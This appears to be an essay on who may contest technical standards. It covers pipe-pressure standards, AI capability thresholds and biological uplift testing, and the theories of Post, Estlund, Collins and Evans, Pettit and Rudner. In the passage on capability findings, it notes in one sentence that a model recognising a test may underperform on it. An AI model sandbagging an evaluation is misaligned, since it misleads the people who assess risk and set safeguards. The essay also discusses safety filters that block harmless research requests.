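# Expert authority and democratic contestation in setting technical standards

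## The two demands, and what standards and capability thresholds are

A technical standard is a documented specification or test method that a recognised body has agreed and that people use to judge products or practices. Standards exist for water pipes, radio transmitters, food-safety management and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists write nearly all of them. But a standard can determine what a factory may sell or how much danger a neighbourhood lives with, and citizens of a democracy expect a say in such decisions.

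Democratic legitimacy depends on contestation, which means that anyone may openly challenge a claim, a rule or a decision and has a right to an answer. But engineers and scientists earn trust as experts by excluding claims that fail their tests, however many people believe them. The legal scholar Robert Post calls the acceptance that a government earns through open debate "democratic legitimation", and citizens' access to reliable knowledge "democratic competence". Suppose a town adopts a standard for the pressure its water pipes must withstand. One resident thinks the figure is too low for a street of old houses. Another thinks the laboratory's pressure gauge is wrong. Both are contesting the standard, but the engineers owe the first resident a discussion about safety and cost, and can probably do little more for the second than produce the calibration records. Objections are harder to handle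 when one letter makes both complaints, as often happens.

AI has given the problem a new form. Several companies now publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The claim that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon is a little like the claim that a pipe will hold. How similar the two claims are depends on what standards are and how they work.

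### What a standard is and who writes one

The main international standards bodies define a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses this definition. Consensus does not require unanimity, only that no sustained and substantial opposition remains after the committee's members have considered the objections.

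Carnahan and Phelps use a pipe to illustrate the difference between performance and design standards. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test for it, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard fixes the metal, gauge and diameter, so a manufacturer can't switch to steel even if steel would work better. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for innovation. They also warn that a standard for the safety of a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about the heating element. A product can therefore pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that the committee didn't cover.

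The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. Engineers also write standards through their professional association, the IEEE, and Europe has its own bodies, including CEN and CENELEC. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found that industry consortia and government AI institutes also publish guidance and benchmarks, which often serve as standards without going through the formal procedure. They also note that, even for the formal procedure, many institutions have hardly any public record of who proposed a standard or took part in drafting it.

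### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Nobody has to follow a standard just because it exists. Standards most often gain force through law, when legislators cite them rather than redo the committee's technical work. In the European Union, the Commission can request a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to have met the law. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards of this kind for the EU's AI Act. American regulators more often require outside testing or certification. Carnahan and Phelps cite children's products, which need independent testing, and radio transmitters, which need a certificate from a private body approved by the Federal Communications Commission.

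Buyers can have much the same effect. When a dominant purchaser demands a certificate, its suppliers comply whether or not any statute applies. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because general-purpose models have customers in every sector and no single buyer dominates. Trade rules add some pressure, since World Trade Organization members agree to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though with broad exceptions. In liability cases, a court deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care may treat a published standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what careful firms do.

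### Testing, certifying and accrediting

The official vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), distinguishes between "tested", "certified" and "accredited", which people use almost interchangeably. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object according to a set procedure. Someone then reviews the results and decides whether they show that the object meets the stated requirement. An attestation is the formal statement that follows a favourable decision. It is called a declaration if the maker issues it, and a certification if the issuer is independent of the maker and has no interest in the object as a user. Accreditation is an attestation by an outside body that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

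For the pipe, a committee writes the pressure requirement, a laboratory bursts some samples, a certifier reads the test report and issues a certificate, and an accreditor checks the certifier. The chain has to end somewhere, and according to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditors declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, and some bodies also assess one another as peers. The top of the chain can also change. The International Accreditation Forum ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its page *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

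Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside tester who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing the maker's own assessment. An AI company that hires such testers and then publishes a verdict on its own model has therefore made a declaration rather than obtained a certificate. Carnahan and Phelps say that declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. An assessor may also conclude that the evidence has not shown that a requirement is met, which is a weaker finding than a breach. For example, failing to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability does not show that the model has it. Even a favourable attestation carries no legal guarantee of its own.

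### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, expressed as a likelihood and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

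A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become required. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers the example of a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The example describes what a model can do but includes no probability or number of deaths, so readers must infer how much harm would follow. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on capability or risk from a compute threshold, which is a quantity of computing used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

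Risk is what people actually care about, but thresholds can't all be based on it because the risk from AI is hard to estimate. AI has caused few past disasters, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this problem with AI developers at a 2025 summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records some resistance to using novelty as an excuse, since nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to talk about thresholds. Capabilities can at least be tested, but they are an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on how many malicious people can access the model and how well society has prepared.

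Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is too much, then building a risk model, which traces the routes from an AI model's abilities to actual harm, and using it to find the level of ability at which risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. They think risk estimates should inform the threshold without dictating it, at least until the estimates improve. When they wrote, companies had mostly skipped the beginning of this procedure, asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but paying less attention to how likely that was.

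### Four decisions behind one biological threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold for help with biological weapons and then applies it to a model has to make four decisions, whether or not they notice.

1. The risk tolerance: how much harm, at what probability, is acceptable?
2. The capability threshold: what level of ability in a model would push the risk above that tolerance?
3. The capability finding: does this particular model have that ability?
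4. The response: what must the developer do, or stop doing, if it does?

In standards terms, the risk tolerance and the capability threshold together make up the stated requirement. The capability finding covers everything from testing to attestation. The response belongs to the law or company policy that refers to the standard, not to the standard itself.

Koessler and colleagues illustrate what a risk tolerance might look like with a company that, by deploying a model, could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. No experiment can establish whether that is too much. The answer depends on how one weighs possible deaths against benefits, how much expense one would impose to reduce the danger, and how cautious to be when every estimate is shaky. The benefits come from the same source as the danger. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team reviews suspicious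 activity at Google DeepMind, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make a vaccine. Regulators in older industries have reached very different answers. For an event that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. Some of that spread reflects different activities, but better calculations seem unlikely to remove the rest, so the decision about how much risk to accept looks political.

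Legislators have so far specified how severe a catastrophic harm must be, but not a number for what probability of it is tolerable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige companies to address catastrophic risks, which the statutes define as risks of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than a billion dollars in damage.

To get from a tolerance to a capability threshold, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from a simple product:

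Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm from a success. In an invented example, ten groups each try once a year with a one in 100,000 chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people, so the expected toll is one death a year. If society will tolerate one further expected death a year, the capability threshold belongs where a model doubles the chance of success. If a success would instead kill 100,000 people, the same tolerance allows that chance to rise by only a tenth. With one attempt a year and 10,000 deaths per success, it allows the chance to rise to eleven times its original level. Across these cases the threshold ranges from 1.1 to 11 times the original chance, even though the tolerance is the same.

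So far this is a technical question, but the facts needed to answer it are missing. Anterola and colleagues could put rough figures on cyberattacks, which happen constantly and leave records. For sophisticated biological attacks, they found effectively no attempts, no observed complete success and only hypothetical harm, and they concluded that no defensible number yet exists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes continuing disagreement among specialists over which barriers hold attackers back and whether AI lowers them. The barriers matter because P is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. A model that triples the chance of getting through one stage triples P, but P may remain tiny if another stage is still nearly impossible.

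This decision also involves values. Someone has to choose whose abilities to worry about, a novice's or an expert team's, and what to compare the model with. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces an earlier threshold of the AI company Anthropic, which compared attackers who had its model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023. OpenAI chose the tools of 2021. The same model may appear less dangerous when the baseline is later. Thresholds also change, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Where a company never states how much risk it will tolerate, the capability threshold has to serve that purpose, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes of one company's policy.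 A single sentence then contains the first two decisions, and an outsider cannot tell which part of it is a judgement about acceptable deaths and which part is a claim about biology.

The capability finding looks like the most technical of the four. Testers ask the model questions, give it laboratory problems, or compare people working with it to people working without it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's recent tests, which used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Its accuracy does not depend on anyone's views on vaccines or terrorism.

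The finding is still hard to make. In one series of Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and help from Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. The cutoff, set in advance, was 2. Testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

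Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model in the same position, in slightly different words. The company "treats" the model as having the lower capability, which is not quite the same as finding that it does. A company can take precautions without waiting for proof, and when it does, it has already begun the response.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the logic as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability, stricter safeguards follow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to automatic filters, access controls and security measures for its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A developer could also respond by notifying a regulator, running further tests or holding the model back. Whether a filter stops dangerous requests is a technical question, and testers can measure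 how often it fails. How many harmless requests it may block is a different kind of question, because blocking them hinders researchers doing ordinary work.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also offers the 5.1 generation to the public as Fable and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, so any finding about what it can do applies to both. They differ in who may use which abilities, and changing that can raise or lower the risk even when the model stays the same.

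## Philosophical arguments about who may reject a claim

Calibration records may settle the complaint about the pipe engineers' gauge, but not the one about the pressure limit. It is harder to explain why the engineers are entitled to make the final decision about the gauge, or how far that entitlement extends. Lawyers, philosophers and sociologists have offered several explanations, not all of them compatible.

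### Post on public debate and professional advice

Robert Post approaches the problem through the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. According to Judge Thomas Ambro and the lawyer Paul Safier, his 2012 book on the subject opens with the oak tree in his backyard, which he knows is there because he trusts his senses. He can't learn that cigarettes cause cancer that way, so he has to rely on people who have studied the question.

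*Democracy, expertise, and academic freedom* (Arena, 2015), a review of Post's book of the same title, lists the three purposes of free speech that Post considers: advancing knowledge, letting individuals fulfil themselves, and making self-government possible. Post rejects the first because a free market of ideas admits every opinion, whereas knowledge grows only where people can sort correct ideas from incorrect ones. He rejects the second because American law leaves much personal expression unprotected. He accepts the third. People govern themselves when they can see the law as their own, which requires that the government respond to public opinion and that everyone have a chance to influence that opinion. Officials who could silence views they thought false would be shaping the opinion they are supposed to answer to, so the law has to treat all speakers as equals, including foolish ones.

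An equal right to speak does not make anyone correct, though. Citizens who debate a tobacco law without reliable knowledge of what smoking does will govern themselves badly. Reliable knowledge comes from disciplines, whose members share conventions about what they may question and what counts as an anomaly or as proof. A chemistry journal that gave every submission an equal hearing would soon be of little use to chemists. Democracy therefore depends on institutions that give claims unequal hearings, which democratic equality forbids. Post acknowledges this when he calls competence "both incompatible with democratic legitimation and required by it" (quoted in Collins and Skover, 2012, *The Guardians of Knowledge in the Modern State*).

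His solution is to apply the two principles in different settings. Suppose a dentist tells a patient to have her amalgam fillings removed because mercury can leach from them into her body. The American Dental Association holds that the fillings are not dangerous. The First Amendment does not protect the dentist's advice to a patient, and a patient injured by it may sue for malpractice. If the dentist published the same opinion in a newspaper, she would be taking part in public debate, and the state could not punish her for contradicting her profession. The cases differ because the law treats newspaper readers as independent adults who can make up their own minds, but treats the patient as someone who depends on the dentist and can't easily check what she says.

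Ambro and Safier objected that judges know too little to pick winners in disputes between experts. Post (2012), in *Understanding the First Amendment*, replied that judges do this in almost every malpractice case where the expert witnesses disagree, and again whenever they decide whether to admit an expert's testimony. When they hold back in public debate, they do so because citizens don't want the government to control public opinion, and their competence has little to do with it. (Post supported the point with a malpractice opinion that Ambro himself had written. As Collins and Skover note, the court in that case had decided that it needed no expert at all.)

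When the two principles conflict, Post puts legitimation first, because anything the state does to support expertise presupposes that the state may legitimately act, and its legitimacy comes from open public debate. He accepts that constitutional law therefore can't stop the public from abandoning reliable knowledge for wishful thinking.

In an essay on the press, the law professor Joseph Blocher challenged Post on whether expert knowledge informs democratic decisions at all, since the law treats an expert's finding as one more opinion once it enters public debate. Post conceded that no constitutional rule can guarantee that it will. The state can run schools and fund research, and people who talk nonsense in public may suffer politically for it. Much also depends on journalists. In Post's terms, a "neutral" newspaper reports only that two sides disagree about whether smoking is harmful,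 which helps anyone who can manufacture a disagreement, as the tobacco industry did. An "objective" newspaper also reports what researchers have established. But Post does not want the law to protect journalism as a discipline like medicine, because the government would then have grounds to police journalists as it polices doctors. The link between expert knowledge and public opinion thus depends on habits that the law can encourage but not enforce, which seems a weak point in a theory that makes competence a requirement of democracy.

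### A standards committee under Post's rule

A standards committee fits neither of Post's settings well. Its members are mostly specialists who argue about burst tests and sample sizes by the conventions of their disciplines, but they have no equivalent of the dentist's patient. The patient chose the dentist and can sue her, while the people who live above the pipe have generally never heard of the committee. The committee isn't a public forum either, since a stranger can't walk in and expect an equal say. Its standards may also gain legal force, as harmonised standards do in Europe.

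A committee member who attacks a draft standard in a newspaper is taking part in public debate, and a laboratory that tests pipes for a manufacturer is providing a professional service. The standard itself is harder to classify. Post says that the boundary of public discourse depends on a judgement about which kinds of communication people need in order to form public opinion, and he expects that boundary to remain controversial. On that test, how much danger residents should accept is probably a matter for public debate, and how the pipe behaves under pressure is a question for engineers. A committee settles both in one document and often in one figure. For example, a limit of ten bar might combine a measured bursting point with a chosen safety margin.

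Post's ranking of the two principles is more useful than his division into settings. If legislators give a standard legal force, the state is acting, and good engineering alone does not make that action legitimate. The legislators can reasonably answer that they were elected and chose to rely on the committee. That answer is less convincing if nobody in the legislature can tell which parts of the standard are measurements and which are decisions about safety and cost.

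Arena also questions Post's inclusion of legal scholars among those with disciplinary knowledge, because their expertise concerns political matters and they have no agreed method for settling disputes. His example is Post's own book, which defends an interpretation of the Constitution that rests on contested views about democracy. He concludes that such expertise belongs with legitimation, where everyone's voice counts equally. Standards committees also include such experts. A specialist in risk policy may know better than anyone how nuclear and aviation regulators arrived at their limits, but no experiment will confirm the limit she recommends for water pipes. If Arena is right, her credentials don't entitle her to dismiss a resident who would rather pay for a stronger pipe.

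Under Post's theory, judges must also decide who counts as an expert, which requires them to work out why chemistry produces knowledge and astrology does not. Collins and Skover doubt that judges are equipped to do this, citing Justice Stephen Breyer's remark that most judges lack scientific training. They also ask what happens when the best-informed people have an interest in the outcome. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, defence officials argued that publishing a secret study of American policy in Vietnam would seriously compromise national security. Had the judges deferred to that expertise, the newspapers would have lost. The same worry applies to an AI company's employees, who may know more than any outsider about what their model can do, but whose employer sells it.

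Collins and Skover suspect that harm explains the cases better than disciplinary authority does. On their reading, courts punish the dentist because a patient relied on false advice and suffered for it. This reading is useful for standards because a wrong pressure figure can injure people who never asked anyone for advice. It still leaves open who decides that the figure is wrong. Courts address that question partly by asking how a witness came to believe something. Blocher points out in *Free Speech and Justified True Belief* that even correct evidence needs a proper foundation. Calibration records provide such a foundation, because they give the doubtful resident a reason to believe the engineers other than their profession.

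### Estlund on knowing and ruling

Even if everyone agreed on who the experts were, that would not show that the experts should be in charge. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon, for example, knows more than the patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and it is tempting to use superior knowledge.

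Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, argues that nobody's wisdom is visible enough for all reasonable citizens to accept it as grounds for being ruled. He is responding to a tempting argument for giving power to those who know best, which has three premises: political claims can be true or false, a few people know the truth about them much better than the rest, and their knowledge is a strong moral reason for giving them power. Socrates denied the second premise because he thought nobody was wise enough. Some economists and political theorists have denied the first, treating votes as expressions of preference that can't be right or wrong. Estlund thinks that doctrine is too exotic to rest the case for democracy on. He grants that there are better and worse answers and that some people know them better, but he asks how everyone else is supposed to identify those people.

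Estlund therefore requires that the justification for political authority be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Without this restriction, anyone, however unreasonable, could veto any government. He excludes the crazy and the vicious, such as people who believe that their race has a right to rule others, and leaves open which other views are disqualified. To critics who find this elitist, he replies that the alternative is to let Nazis block an otherwise sound justification. Other critics object that only true views should be able to block a justification. Estlund answers that a justification may have to satisfy mistaken views too, since even if the pope is in direct contact with God, the state may not coerce atheists for reasons drawn from Catholic doctrine.

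Estlund thinks a procedure must have some tendency to get things right as well as being fair, since a coin toss is fair but would be an unacceptable way to choose tax laws. His model is the jury. A jailer must carry out a verdict even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make juries better than chance. Similarly, someone taxed more than is just may still have to pay if a working democracy passed the law after hearing her objections. Democracy must be more accurate than a random choice and the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view, but it need not be the most accurate procedure available.

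The main objection comes from Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*. She imagines a town deciding whether to build a bridge. The decision depends only on whether the bridge will be stable, and the town engineer is competent to judge that it will. A vote on its stability would be redundant, or even crazy. Peter generalises this into what she calls the authority dilemma. If someone can tell which decisions are correct, the town should follow that person, which isn't democratic. If the town votes anyway, it must have a reason other than accuracy. She thinks the same dilemma arises for Estlund's claim that democracy tends to produce correct decisions, because someone must be able to recognise correct decisions in order to make that claim.

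A comparison with jury trials partly supports Estlund. People trust cross-examination because they can see how it exposes lies and mistakes, even when they don't know who was really guilty. So it seems possible to judge a procedure without already knowing the right answers. The defence is stronger where a record of results exists, as with pipes, since anyone can count how many of those that met a standard burst over the years. For rare catastrophes, such as a sophisticated biological attack, there are almost no results to count, and confidence in the procedure has to rest on how well designed it seems.

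Peter proposes that democratic decisions are appropriate where nobody has independent authority on what the correct answer is. This suits a standards committee better than Post's division does, because it distinguishes between kinds of question, whereas Post distinguishes between settings. The engineer has authority on the bursting point, but nobody has comparable authority on how many bursts a town should tolerate. The bridge example works only because Peter stipulates that stability is the sole consideration. Many clauses in standards involve only one consideration, but few whole standards do.

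### Collins and Evans on how far expertise extends

Peter's rule assumes that a town can recognise its engineer. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans considered cases where it can't. Their field, science studies, examines how scientists reach agreement, and for about thirty years researchers in it had been showing that experiment and theory alone do not settle scientific disputes. Collins and Evans accepted those findings but thought that their colleagues had lost the ability to say who is an expert.

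In "The Third Wave of Science Studies", Collins and Evans distinguish two problems with technical decision-making. The problem of legitimacy is that the public will resist decisions made by a closed group of accredited specialists. They think science studies had solved this problem, at least on paper, by showing that people outside the group also have useful knowledge. The problem of extension is how far to widen participation. They fear that decisions will stall if there is no limit. They admit that experts who make decisions in secret are still the more common problem in practice, but suspect that officials might resist outsiders less if somebody could say where the widening stops.

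Governments can rarely wait to see whose claims hold up before choosing expert advisers, because they have to decide whether to ban a food or approve a fuel while specialists still disagree. Collins and Evans therefore treat expertise as something real that a person acquires through experience, not merely as a label that others confer.

In a highly specialised field such as the detection of gravitational waves, perhaps a dozen scientists or half a dozen groups have the experience to judge a disputed result. On this view, everyone else, including other scientists, is in the position of the general public. A distinguished physicist on a panel about pathogens would have only an ordinary citizen's standing. Outsiders with scientific training can even be a hazard, because they tend to be more certain than the people doing the work. They learn of a dispute from journals and colleagues, who leave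 out most of the doubts.

Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise know the field's language and problems well enough to discuss them seriously with those who do the work, but can't do that work themselves. An art critic who has never made an installation has interactional expertise. A consumer representative who has sat on a pipe standards committee for ten years might have it too, and could notice when an engineer's preference is being treated as a measured result.

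Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans use the term "experience-based experts" for people whose specialist skill comes from experience that no degree recognises. They dislike the more common phrase "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert and the phrase suggests that anybody could qualify. A plumber who has spent thirty years repairing joints under the old street would count as an experience-based expert, but living there for thirty years would not make a resident one, though she has every right to object to the risk.

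Collins and Evans separate a technical side of decisions, where people contribute because of what they know, from a political side, where they take part as citizens or because they have a stake in the outcome. Scientists belong to both. Politics does influence the technical side. The historian Steven Shapin showed that brain scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh observed features that matched their positions in local politics. Collins and Evans accept his finding, but they don't think it follows that the brain scientists should have consulted the town's politicians, since even a widespread bias isn't a legitimate reason for a technical conclusion.

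### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Their best-known test case comes from another sociologist, Brian Wynne, who studied hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Rain had brought radioactive caesium down on the high pastures, and in June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but caesium levels did not fall as the scientists had predicted. The prediction relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, it remained available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it. Restrictions on the last farms ended only in 2012.

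The farmers could not have measured caesium, but they knew things about sheep and hills that the scientists did not. In one trial, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral that takes up caesium, on fenced plots and kept sheep on them to see whether it helped. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition if fenced in, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists went ahead but later abandoned the trial for much the same reason.

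Collins and Evans read Wynne's study as describing a failure of communication between two groups of specialists, though many other readers took it as an argument for public participation in science. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep and the scientists had it in radioactivity, but the scientists lacked even the interactional expertise needed to understand what the farmers were telling them. On this reading, the ministry should have brought the farmers into the technical work, but that is no reason to include everyone with an interest in the result, such as Londoners who ate lamb but knew nothing about grazing.

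The explanation fits the fenced plots well, but it fits the farmers' suspicions about Sellafield less well. The farms lay near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many farmers suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. They suspected this partly because of what they knew of the land, and partly because they had stopped believing decades of official reassurance. They were disputing which questions the scientists should investigate, and it isn't obvious that expertise in sheep or caesium determines who may take part in that dispute.

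### Who decides what the question is

Critics objected to roughly this point. Jasanoff (2003) argued in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* that the case for public participation had never rested mainly on what the public knows. Citizens take part because those who hold power in a democracy must answer to them, and because someone outside the expert circle must be able to challenge how officials have framed a problem before the experts begin to solve it. What counts as relevant expertise depends on that framing and varies between political cultures. Wynne's reply, *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, made the related argument that Collins and Evans treated public issues as ready-made factual questions, when people often disagree about what the issue is.

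In their reply, *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys*, Collins and Evans agreed that framing a question is political and did not want to reserve it for experts. But they argued that someone still has to answer the question once it is framed, and that knowing the framing was political doesn't help a minister decide whose answer to believe. They later proposed an advisory body to report how far the experts agree.

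This reply is convincing about the bentonite trial. Whether penned sheep lose condition is a factual question, and a hill farmer's answer is worth more than a Londoner's however the issue is framed. The reply is less convincing about standards, because framing continues during the technical work. Testers who measure an AI model's uplift, for example, still have to choose their subjects and their baseline. They also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. On Collins and Evans's scheme, only specialists would normally be present when these choices are made.

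Collins and Evans also make a concession that helps their critics. They say only specialists should judge gravitational waves because that is how things work in the kind of society they like, and they don't claim to have proved the point. Most people probably share that preference. But citizens may reasonably ask to discuss a boundary that rests on a shared preference, especially when specialists want to extend that boundary from gravitational waves to food safety.

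### Pettit on contesting decisions

If people can dispute where the boundary between technical and political questions lies, a democracy needs somewhere for them to do so. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that channels for challenging decisions matter more to legitimacy than votes on them. He starts from a definition of freedom under which a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time without having to justify it. A government that can act as it likes is in the master's position, even when it acts well. For Pettit, whether people are free under a government depends less on whether they consented to its power than on whether they can effectively contest how it uses that power.

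Elections alone don't protect minorities, since a majority can outvote the same minority every time. Pettit compares voters to authors and wants citizens to be editors as well, able to send back a text they didn't write. For this, decision-makers must give reasons, so that there is something to challenge; the people affected need a way to make their challenge heard; and whoever hears it must be impartial and able to change the result. Objectors don't get a veto. Pettit thinks that tribunals, ombudsmen and independent boards often handle complaints better than a parliament would.

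In the pipe example, Pettit's view gives the resident who distrusts the gauge a right to have someone other than the laboratory examine her complaint, but not a right to an equal vote on the reading. The resident who distrusts the pressure limit has the same right to a hearing, but an inspection can't settle her objection, and whoever hears it must be able to send the limit back for reconsideration. Reviewers can agree to hear a letter that makes both complaints without first separating them.

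A channel for complaints can also hide a lack of authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress for AI systems, much as Pettit would. But he points to the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board can make Meta's moderation of speech more acceptable without explaining why Meta should hold that power. An AI company that invited appeals against its capability findings would be in a similar position if it had chosen the tolerable level of risk by itself. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is rightful, whereas Estlund uses it to mean that exercising power is morally permissible. A popular appeals board could give a company legitimacy in Abiri's sense but not in Estlund's.

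Several of these positions can coexist. Estlund denies that knowledge confers a right to rule, and Collins and Evans don't claim that it does. They want specialists to decide technical questions and politics to settle the rest. Peter's rule for sorting questions is compatible with both views. Post and Pettit also agree on a good deal. Post protects the resident's right to say in public that the gauge is wrong, but only Pettit requires someone to reply to her, at least once the standard binds her.

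The main conflict is between Collins and Evans, who want to settle the limits of participation in advance, and Jasanoff and Wynne, who think those limits are part of the dispute. Pettit's approach offers a compromise. Specialists could decide provisionally who may participate and start work, provided that outsiders can challenge that decision as well as the results. This would have given the Cumbrian farmers a hearing about Sellafield as well as about the fenced plots. It would also give a hearing to the tobacco company in Post's example, which would use it to keep a settled question open. Someone would therefore need the authority to dismiss objections that had already been properly answered, and enough knowledge to recognise them. Estlund's question about how everyone else is to identify the people who know would then apply to that person. Answering objections also takes up specialists'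 time, and a manufacturer can usually afford to keep objecting for longer than a hill farmer can.

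## Value judgements inside technical findings, and when many judges beat a few

Anyone who dismisses an objection on technical grounds has decided that the evidence against it is strong enough. The problem of inductive risk implies that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. If so, specialists make a value judgement whenever they announce a finding, even on a question as technical as whether Peter's bridge will stand.

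### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953) gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses they can't fully verify, so they have to judge when a hypothesis is probable enough to accept. How probable it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should be surer than someone who certifies that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

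Rudner located the value judgement within scientific method. Other philosophers had pointed out that scientists choose topics they care about and bring their prejudices to the laboratory, but defenders of value-free science could accept this and reply that it lay outside the method. When there is no effect to find, a statistical test at the 5% level will still give a false positive about one time in twenty, and researchers have no strict theoretical reason for preferring 5% to 1%. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

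Three years later Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. A physician who might give it to children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who might give it to monkeys. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, whereas both can use a single probability. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people apply them to far more purposes than any scientist could weigh.

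Rudner had already considered this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he counted the point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. In practice, Rudner's point probably matters little when the estimate is firm, since few decisions would change if the probability were 11% instead of 10%. It matters more when the evidence only narrows the probability to between 1% and 30% and someone has to choose which figure to report.

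Jeffrey's reply also helps a certifier less than it helps a scientist. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, he held that what people call accepting a hypothesis is choosing an action. Issuing a certificate is an action, and a law or a company's policy has usually fixed its consequences beforehand. Like the physician, a certifier therefore has to weigh the consequences of error, even if Jeffrey is right that scientists don't. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

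### From a probability to a certificate

Jeffrey's paper also provides a way to work out exactly where the values enter. He used the Bayes criterion, under which a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the best total.

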